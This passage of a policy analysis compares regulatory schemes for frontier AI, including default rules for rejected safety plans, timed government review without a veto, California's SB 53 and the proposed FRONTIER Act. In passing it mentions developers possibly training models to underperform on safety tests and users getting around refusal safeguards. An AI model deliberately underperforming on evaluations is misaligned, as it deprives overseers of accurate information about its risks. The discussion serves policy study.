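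The inspector general also found areas that had no approved plan and still exceeded a limit after the deadline for meeting it. The office recommended that EPA formally disapprove the plans for those areas or find them missing, either of which would have started the two-year period for a federal plan. EPA agreed. EPA may have delayed for innocent reasons, but an agency that must write a substitute for each plan it rejects has a reason to put off rejecting plans.

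The backlog has persisted. When the Biden administration left office in January 2025, 685 plans were unresolved and 322 of them were overdue, according to *Administrator Zeldin Takes Action to Prioritize Cooperative Federalism, Improve Air Quality Faster*, a press release in which EPA blamed that administration for the delays. The overdue share, 47%, was higher than in 2021, although the total had fallen. In October 2025 an environmental group sued EPA over at least 136 California submissions that it alleged were overdue (Reilly, 2025, *Suit alleges EPA foot-dragging on California air cleanup plans*). In June 2026 EPA announced decisions on 13 Oklahoma revisions, the oldest dating from 2002 (EPA, 2026).

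EPA has also been reluctant to write federal plans, which take a lot of time and staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA at first resisted the job, then wrote modest plans to fill gaps in the states' measures, and only more recently began to write ambitious plans early in the two-year period. EPA's overview listed eleven federal plans in December 2024, including four that dealt with regional haze. EPA does write federal plans, then, but far less often than the number of late and faulty state plans might suggest.

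### The "good neighbor" dispute

Wind carries pollution across state lines, which makes the ozone limit hard or impossible for some states to meet. The Act's "good neighbor" provision therefore requires each state's plan to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet a limit.

A state cannot easily tell in advance how much of its pollution counts as significant. In 2011 EPA calculated the amounts for an earlier set of limits and imposed federal plans in the same rule. Several states objected that they had had no chance to write plans knowing those amounts, and an appeals court agreed. In *EPA v. EME Homer City* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–2. It held that the Act does not require EPA to give states the amounts before their plans are due or to let them try again afterwards. Once EPA has disapproved a plan, it may issue its own at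 any time within the two years. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it unreasonable to make states plan for amounts that EPA had not yet given them.

EPA soon had reason to use this power. In October 2015 it lowered the limit for ozone to 70 parts per billion, which made the states' good neighbor plans due by October 2018. In March 2018 it published computer modelling of where the pollution would go, and in August it advised that a state might reasonably ignore its contribution to another state's ozone if that contribution was below 1 part per billion. Many states relied on both documents. If a state filed a complete plan on the due date, EPA had until 1 April 2020 by law to decide on it.

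EPA did not disapprove the plans of 21 states until February 2023. By then it had newer modelling, and it applied a stricter threshold of 1% of the limit, or 0.7 parts per billion. All 21 states had proposed to do nothing new, arguing that their existing controls were adequate or that they did not contribute significantly to other states' ozone. A month after the disapprovals, EPA issued a federal plan for those states and two more that had submitted nothing. The plan set requirements for power plants in 22 states and for other industries in 20.

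The states and affected companies sued. According to the Congressional Research Service, seven appeals courts suspended the disapprovals for a total of 12 states, and EPA suspended the federal plan in the same states. Two of those courts later decided the cases in full. One upheld the disapprovals for Texas and Louisiana but overturned Mississippi's, because EPA had not adequately explained why the new modelling should determine the outcome. The other overturned Kentucky's, partly because Kentucky had relied on EPA's guidance, including specific comments on a draft of its plan. So informal advice before submission, of the kind Corvane might seek, can limit what an authority may decide later.

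The federal plan reached the Supreme Court in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). EPA had calculated its requirements for a group of 23 states. During the public comment period, critics asked whether the calculations would still hold if some states dropped out. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while the litigation continued, because EPA had probably acted unlawfully by failing to answer the question. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the number of states seemed to make no difference to EPA's method. In December 2024, EPA answered that a smaller or different group would not have changed its conclusions (EPA, 2024). By then it had suspended the plan in all the remaining states, leaving them under requirements it had written for the 2008 ozone limit.

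Under the next administration, EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) proposed in January 2026 to approve the plans of eight states. EPA had disapproved five of them in 2023 (Alabama, Kentucky, Minnesota, Mississippi and Nevada) and had proposed to disapprove the other three (Arizona, New Mexico and Tennessee) but never did. It now evaluates the plans under the 2018 guidance and modelling, which it considers more consistent with the Mississippi and Kentucky rulings. If EPA makes the approvals final, it will no longer have authority to revive the federal plan in those states. No final rule appears to have followed by early October 2026.

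The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Air Quality State Implementation Plans* (2026) object that the proposal relies on outdated modelling and raises health risks in states downwind. A Sierra Club lawyer said in AP's *EPA plan would begin rolling back ‘good neighbor’ rule on downwind pollution* (2026) that the proposal would excuse states whose pollution still harms their neighbours. EPA replies that the states' data are adequate. The states have not submitted stronger plans since 2023, but EPA has changed its mind about which modelling and threshold to use.

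The dispute is a serious problem for the argument that a government-written rule leaves no gap in protection. More than ten years after EPA set the limit, the states' plans contain no new commitments and the federal plan is suspended. The main obstacle was that courts could suspend both the rejection and the federal plan. A long wait for the federal plan was not the cause this time, because EPA began work on it before rejecting the states' plans and issued it a month afterwards. A statute for AI would therefore have to specify which rule applies to the developer during a lawsuit. If the developer's own rejected plan applies, a well-funded company can operate under that plan by suing.

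### From states to AI developers

No AI bill or published proposal appears to combine a plan from each developer with a mandatory government rule for any developer whose plan is rejected. The closest provision may be in the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to issue common rules for developers of general-purpose models if their code of practice is late or inadequate. But that code is a single document for the whole industry, and the Commission is not required to issue the rules.

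It would be easier in one respect to impose a substitute rule on a developer than on a state. The US Constitution does not let the federal government order a state to pass laws, so the Clean Air Act pressures states by withholding highway money and regulates their industries directly if they still refuse. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the highway sanction partly because it affected a fairly small share of a state's budget. Congress can simply order a developer to follow a substitute rule and fine it for disobeying, provided the rule survives the free-speech objections that a ban would also face.

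However, the arguments for letting a state write the first draft are stronger than those for letting a company do so. A state must hold public hearings before it submits a plan, and its voters breathe most of the air the plan covers, whereas a developer answers mainly to its investors. The good neighbor plans are the closest comparison because they concern harm to people outside the state that writes the plan, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would likewise be neither employees nor customers of the developer. None of the 21 states whose good neighbor plans EPA rejected had proposed new measures. Some of them may have been right that they owed none, as EPA now believes, but the example suggests that a legislature should expect some developers to submit plans that promise nothing beyond what they already do.

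A larger difference is that monitors can measure ozone directly, so EPA can start from its limit of 70 parts per billion and calculate how much each state has to cut. The parties have still spent years arguing over whether a contribution of 0.7 or 1 part per billion matters and which computer model to trust. An AI authority could adopt a numerical target, such as the one-in-ten-million annual chance of a disaster in the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, but nobody can measure that chance directly. It would be hard to prove that a default rule meets such a target, and a court would have little to check the authority's reasoning against.

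The government may also lack the expertise to write a substitute plan. When EPA writes a federal plan, it can draw on decades of emissions data and on pollution controls that many plants already use. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the obvious American candidate to write such a plan for AI, evaluates models but does not write binding safety rules. Coglianese and Lazer's main reason for letting firms write their own plans is that firms understand their risks better than the government does. If that is true of Corvane, the authority will be poorly placed to write a substitute for its plan. Otherwise, the authority could have written the rules in the first place.

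Supporters have a partial answer to this. The government's rule only has to keep risk low until the developer produces a good plan, so it does not have to be as good as one. Crude restrictions are much easier to write than effective safeguards, and officials can write them without knowing how to design the safeguards.

### What a default rule for AI could contain

Schuett and colleagues want regulators to begin with broad principles because the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. But broad principles would make a poor default for when a plan is rejected. Suppose the authority rejects Corvane's plan because it does not make the model "safe and secure", and the default then requires Corvane to make the model safe and secure. Corvane would still not know what it had to do. A default has to be specific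 enough for Corvane to follow without further argument and for an inspector to check. It therefore needs the kind of rule that Schuett and colleagues think is premature in many areas.

They also point out that the right level of detail can differ between requirements. A default rule could be specific about restrictions, such as who may use the model and for what, while leaving open how best to make a model behave safely, which is still unsettled. US regulators have a comparable power to restrict a large bank's activities if its plan for its own orderly failure is deficient.

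The authority would also need to write the default rule before it rejected anyone's plan. The two years EPA has to write a federal plan would be too long for AI models that developers replace within months. Ayres and Braithwaite's backstop rules, which exist from the start, are a better example. They also remove the authority's reason to delay a rejection, since rejecting a plan would create no drafting work.

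Because EPA can approve part of a plan, a federal plan sometimes has to replace only the faulty part. A default for AI could work the same way, with a separate rule for each chapter of the safety plan. If the authority accepted Corvane's security measures but not its safeguards against misuse, only the default on misuse would apply. For Corvane, such a rule might look like this, with invented figures:

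| Chapter that the authority rejects | Default rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | The weights stay on servers that Corvane has registered with the authority, and two senior employees must approve any copy | Would not stop a capable foreign intelligence service |
| Access | Corvane serves at most 10,000 customers, checks their identity and keeps records of use for a year | The number is arbitrary, and small customers may lose out |
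| Misuse | Corvane blocks requests on a published list of biological and hacking tasks, and the authority tests the block before release and every month after | Blocks some legitimate research, and users may find ways around it |
| Acting without supervision | The model may work for at most one hour before a person reviews what it has done, and needs permission for each new outside system it enters | Makes the model much less useful, and reviewers may approve without looking |
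| Incidents | Corvane reports serious incidents within 72 hours, and the authority may then lower the customer limit | Depends on Corvane noticing the incident |

An inspector could check most of these requirements without understanding how the model works. None of them specifies how Corvane should test for dangerous capabilities, because there is no agreed method. Instead, the authority runs its own tests, so it needs staff who can do them. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build this expertise quickly even if they rely on principles, and a default rule makes the need more urgent.

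The chapters partly depend on each other. A long period of unsupervised work that might be acceptable for 50 customers Corvane knows well could be reckless for 10,000 it doesn't know. EPA can likewise split a plan only where the parts are separable. An AI authority that found two chapters too closely linked to separate would have to reject both and apply both defaults.

Specific rules also become outdated, as Schuett and colleagues warn. A one-hour limit that is strict this year might be meaningless next year if a newer model can do a week's worth of damage in an hour. The authority could revise the default every six months, keeping the old version in force until the new one is ready. *Ohio v. EPA* suggests that the authority should also justify each restriction separately and show that it makes sense for one developer alone, so that one company's successful lawsuit does not bring down the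 rule for the others.

It is hard to decide how strict the default should be, because Corvane may prefer a mild one to the trouble of writing a good plan, while one that is too severe amounts to a ban. Some models may also be so dangerous that the authority knows of no restrictions that would make it willing to let anyone outside the company use them. If the default allowed their release anyway, the government would be approving a risk that it considers unacceptable. The authority would have to forbid release of those models until the developer submitted a convincing plan, so the scheme would avoid an indefinite ban only for models whose risks the authority already knows how to contain.

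## The case for a timed government review without a veto

Some proposals would give the government a fixed period to test a new model before release, but no power to stop the release. The developer would hear what the testers found and then decide whether to release the model. If the testers had not finished by the deadline, the developer could still release it. Officials would mainly examine the model and its safeguards, and would not have to approve a safety plan or write a replacement for a bad one.

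### Why supporters would leave out the veto

Supporters want the government to learn about a dangerous model before criminals and foreign states can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If officials know that such a model is coming, they can help hospitals, banks and power companies repair their software first, even without a veto.

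The government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no company can match. A developer might know that its model can design a pathogen in theory, but not whether the design would work.

Supporters also want developers to stay responsible for what they release, because a company whose model had government approval could cite that approval to deflect blame after a disaster. A missed review deadline also would not keep a useful product off the market. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" of the Trump administration's version.

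Leaving out the veto may also make the test results more reliable. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog worried that companies would train their models to do badly on tests that could block a release. A developer has less reason to do that if the results cannot block the release, though it may still want to avoid bad publicity.

### OpenAI's blueprint

The most detailed version is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI proposes that Congress first make CAISI permanent and give it more money, freedom to hire quickly and access to classified computers. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member.

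Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The law would also set thresholds for when an updated version needs a new evaluation.

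OpenAI wants the law to set a deadline for the evaluation but does not suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

Suppose the law gives CAISI 60 days, and Corvane submits its model on 2 March. On 20 April CAISI reports that users can easily get around the model's refusal to help with biological weapons, and it recommends that Corvane serve only vetted customers until it fixes the problem. Corvane can follow the advice, or it can publish the finding with its reasons for disagreeing and release the model to everyone. If CAISI has not reported by 1 May, when the 60 days end, Corvane can release the model.

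Other parts of the blueprint might restrain Corvane. OpenAI would require developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against severe risks and to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. It also wants enforceable penalties for breaking safety obligations and opposes blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm. A company that ignored a specific public warning would probably find it harder to defend itself in court. But OpenAI leaves Congress to define "appropriate", and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to protect the victims.

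The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using a frontier system that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI ran out of time, Corvane could still sell its model to the public, but it might lose government customers unless another evaluator's work counted. Corvane would therefore have some reason to help CAISI finish in time.

### The resemblance to deemed approval

Under OpenAI's scheme nothing is ever approved, yet a missed deadline has the same immediate effect as deemed approval.

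| By the deadline, the authority has ... | Deemed approval | Review without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Found no serious problem | It approves, and the developer may release the model | It reports, and the developer may release the model |
| Found a serious problem | It rejects, and the default on rejection applies | It recommends changes, and the developer may release the model anyway |
| Not finished | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model |

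Until 2016, US chemical law worked much like the middle column. A manufacturer could generally start making a new chemical if the review period ended without EPA acting. Since then, EPA has had to reach a decision first.

Under deemed approval, reviewers who are running late can keep a model off the market by rejecting its safety plan. Without a veto, they have no reason to reject a plan for lack of time, and they can keep testing after the release and warn the public later. But they lose the bargaining power that makes a developer take their questions seriously. A developer that expects bad results would have reason to answer slowly, and OpenAI's blueprint has no provision for pausing the deadline.

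### Executive Order 14409

The US government already has a voluntary scheme of this kind. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the same date as OpenAI's blueprint. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

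The order also told the agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Press reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release. If the partners get the model some weeks before the public does, officials have longer than 30 days to act on what they find.

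Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The order does not require the government to report its findings or make recommendations. It concerns cyberattacks, while OpenAI's blueprint also covers biological weapons and loss of control. It does not name CAISI, though it gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, a consulting role.

A draft that Trump abandoned in May set the period at 90 days, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also proposed a review of up to 30 days before release.

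The order expressly bars using its section on frontier models to require a licence or any other permission, so developers may refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

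Refusing to take part may be risky in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation could be close to mandatory, because a company that refused might face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The order's ban on licensing applies to only one section, and agencies keep all their other powers, including the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

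### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document a draft and was unsure whether it was final. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

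Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House planned to give details of the framework only to companies that take part. The public does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, who the trusted partners are or what happens if the government needs more than 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the administration had still not released the framework, and it remained unpublished in October.

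A detailed list of tests could help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass, so there is reason to keep that part of the framework secret. But those risks don't explain why the review period and procedure must be secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, also criticised the secrecy. The secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

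Secrecy is a bigger problem for a review without a veto than for one with a veto. An authority with a veto can act on a secret finding, whereas OpenAI's scheme relies on published findings that the developer has to answer. If the findings are secret, a developer can ignore them without customers, investors or Congress knowing. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who supports OpenAI's blueprint, prefers mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency because he thinks classified testing is more likely to turn into a licensing system that nobody voted for.

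The administration may change the arrangement again. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" with 120 days to make recommendations, so its report is due in early February 2027. Its remit includes standards for advanced models and a possible duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, who leads it, wants the government to be informed at each step without "holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His position is close to the case for review without a veto, although he was not discussing a particular scheme.

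### CAISI's capacity

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the mandatory evaluation OpenAI proposes would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. If the agency were too small, most models would reach the public when the deadline passed, without a completed evaluation.

CAISI is very small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and his replacement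 resigned after a few months.

CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI also had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its first agreements with developers date from 2024, so it may have averaged about two evaluations a month. That average does not show how long each evaluation took or how thorough it was, and a legislature would need to know both to choose a sensible deadline.

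Even a modest workload could overwhelm a small office. If five developers each submitted four models a year, and CAISI had two teams that each needed 45 days per model, the teams could finish about 16 evaluations a year. At least four of the 20 models would not be fully evaluated. That number would rise if several developers submitted at once, because some models would spend most of the review period waiting for a team.

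OpenAI's blueprint addresses this concern by making the evaluation mandatory only after CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. But the blueprint does not specify who decides when that has happened, and Congress might never provide the money. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides those laws before CAISI is ready, neither the states nor the federal government will have a working system. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has consistently met a review deadline for, say, a year.

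Money would not solve every problem, because researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

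CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under its direction, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think CAISI might get more money and attention if it were closer to the president.

Supporters can fairly reply that any review needs capable staff, and that an understaffed office with no veto would at least produce some information without delaying the industry or endorsing plans it had not read.

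### After an alarming result

The journalist Shakeel Hashim observed that OpenAI's blueprint is unclear about what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to release. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* and raises the same problem, but mostly welcomes the proposal. He finds it hard to object to an evaluation that has a time limit and does not block a release by itself. He expects that if the result were alarming enough, the president and the security agencies would act with or without legal authority, and the major developers would cooperate.

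The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June makes that prediction plausible, but it also weakens the claim that developers would keep the final decision. If officials can stop a release by other means, the government effectively has a veto, with no published criteria, deadline or clear right of appeal. A supporter could answer that such action would be rare, while a formal veto would affect every release. A moderately bad result is a harder case, because it might not persuade the president to act even though a careful developer would delay the release.

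The value of the review therefore depends on how often somebody acts on a warning. The earlier calculation of when a wait is worthwhile assumed that the authority would stop any danger it found. Without a veto, it also has to include r, the probability that the developer or the government acts in time:

p × q × r × L > c × t.

With the same invented figures for the loss, the cost of waiting and the chance of catching a problem, a 30-day review is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.6% if r is 1, or 1.2% if r is 0.5. If r is 0.5 and the shorter review also halves the chance of catching the problem, p must exceed 2.4%. That is higher than the 1.8% threshold for a 90-day review with a veto, so the shorter review is not always the better choice.

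Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that eight days after the blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed the tests.

A review tied to release, with or without a veto, also can't prevent harm that a model causes before then. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026, while the company was testing the agents. A more capable agent could do much worse before its developer asked to release it. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that evaluations before release may not give the government enough information. It proposes also requiring regular assessments, by organisations that CAISI certifies, of the models' security and how developers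 use their most capable systems internally.

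## The case for published plans, audits and emergency orders instead of approval

Some proposals would let developers release models without waiting for government approval. A developer would publish its safety plan, outside auditors would check whether it followed the plan, and officials could step in only if a model posed an imminent danger. California, New York and Illinois already have laws that require published plans. A bill in Congress would add the audits and the emergency power.

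### Why opponents reject prior approval

Officials can judge a safety plan only by what people know when they approve it, and knowledge about AI goes out of date within months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Disclosure laws are meant to ease the dilemma, because published plans and incident reports give legislators evidence for later laws.

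An approval regime could collect the same evidence. But once the government has approved Corvane's plan, improving it may require another review, which gives Corvane a reason to delay the improvement. Under a disclosure law, Corvane can change its plan the day it learns something, though it can also weaken the plan just as quickly.

Opponents also fear that approval would make the state responsible for whatever goes wrong. American law on medical products suggests that this depends on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's main claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label the FDA had approved. Congress could write an AI approval law that left developers liable.

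The third objection is cost. Approval delays every release, including the harmless ones, while an emergency order delays only the model it names. At the invented figure used earlier, $50 million for each day of waiting, a 90-day review costs $4.5 billion per release. If the government instead issued an emergency order against one release in 20, and each order lasted 135 days, the average cost would be about $340 million per release, roughly $4.2 billion less.

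Approval is worth the extra cost only if more than 3.3% of releases would otherwise cause the disaster, assuming that review catches a dangerous model half the time and an emergency order stops the harm in a quarter of cases. If emergency orders always came too late, the threshold would fall to 1.7%. The case for relying on emergency orders therefore depends a good deal on whether officials would notice the danger in time.

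### Published plans in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the state chose to require disclosure rather than control developers or restrict what their models can do.

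*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by the AI testing organisation METR, summarises SB 53's requirements. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework", a company-wide safety plan that covers, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

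Anyone can read the framework on the company's website. The California Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally. No official has to approve the framework. The state can seek a fine if the framework lacks something the law requires, but it can't reject a complete framework for having weak measures, and a company that commits to very little has few commitments it could breach.

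New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 have the same basic design as SB 53. Kodama and Chen note that the RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists all three laws as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. In each state the developer writes the plan and the public can read it, and none of the laws appears to require an official to accept the plan before a release.

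Verification is the weak point. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. SB 53 does protect employees who work on risk if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

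More than a year after SB 53 passed, California is still settling basic questions about it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They consider the law a critical first step, but want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since finishing their work on the report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. For now, the law's supporters have more evidence about how to run a disclosure scheme than about whether it prevents harm.

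### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a federal disclosure scheme with stronger checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control. The threshold is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Buhl and colleagues considered.

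The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
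| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review the requirements every year. The under secretary would not approve individual frameworks. If Corvane published a framework that didn't meet the requirements, the attorney general could sue for an injunction and a fine of up to $1 million a day. A judge could in effect reject the framework, but only after Corvane had begun using it.

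The annual auditor checks whether Corvane did what its framework promised. The verifier has the harder job of deciding whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large both are. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, because one might expect the model to help cure diseases and the other might not.

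The FRONTIER Act does contain an approval regime, although it applies to verifiers' plans. A verifier needs a licence, and to get one it must send the under secretary a plan that describes its tests and methods. The under secretary must find every element adequate, but has no deadline for deciding. Developers' duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client, so it would never begin if the department never licensed such a verifier.

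The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. Verifiers compete for only a few very large developers, so one might worry that a strict report would lose it a client. The bill's licensing rules are meant to counter this. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that covers up a problem therefore risks its whole business. But victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

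### After an adverse report

Suppose Corvane's verifier reports on 1 June 2028 that users can get around the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The under secretary receives the report at the same time as Corvane. By 15 June, Corvane must tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the problem. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 1 July, Corvane must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the under secretary, and publish the original report with any sensitive passages removed.

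If the opinion is that Corvane's response is inadequate, the bill does not expressly require Corvane to do anything more, and it does not require Corvane to publish the opinion. The under secretary can order a fresh assessment to see whether Corvane has carried out the verifier's recommendations, and Corvane faces fines if it refuses access or lies in its report to the under secretary. One clause requires the under secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The clause is in a list of rules for overseeing verifiers, so it probably applies only to them, though a bold under secretary might read it as a power over developers.

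The verifier must submit an extra report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order.

### Emergency orders that expire

The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An order might stop a release altogether, or it might only bar certain customers or require one function to be switched off until Corvane adds a safeguard. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would not bind people outside the company who had already downloaded the weights.

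The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding of imminent risk. Corvane would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with reasons.

| Step | Limit | Date if the provisional order takes effect on 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane asks for a hearing | 10 days | 11 March |
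| The secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days from the request | 10 April |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner | 15 April |
| A final order issued on 14 April lapses | 90 days | 13 July |

At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the secretary does not issue a final order by 15 April, Corvane can put the model back on the market, and the secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

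Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could mean up to ten years in prison. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause seems to be a response to the improvised withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But it covers only actions based substantially on such a risk, so an official who used export controls and gave another reason, such as trade policy, could try to avoid it.

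### A judge instead of the secretary

Corvane could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, except by arguing that the emergency power was unconstitutional. Even then, a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order. A judge in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

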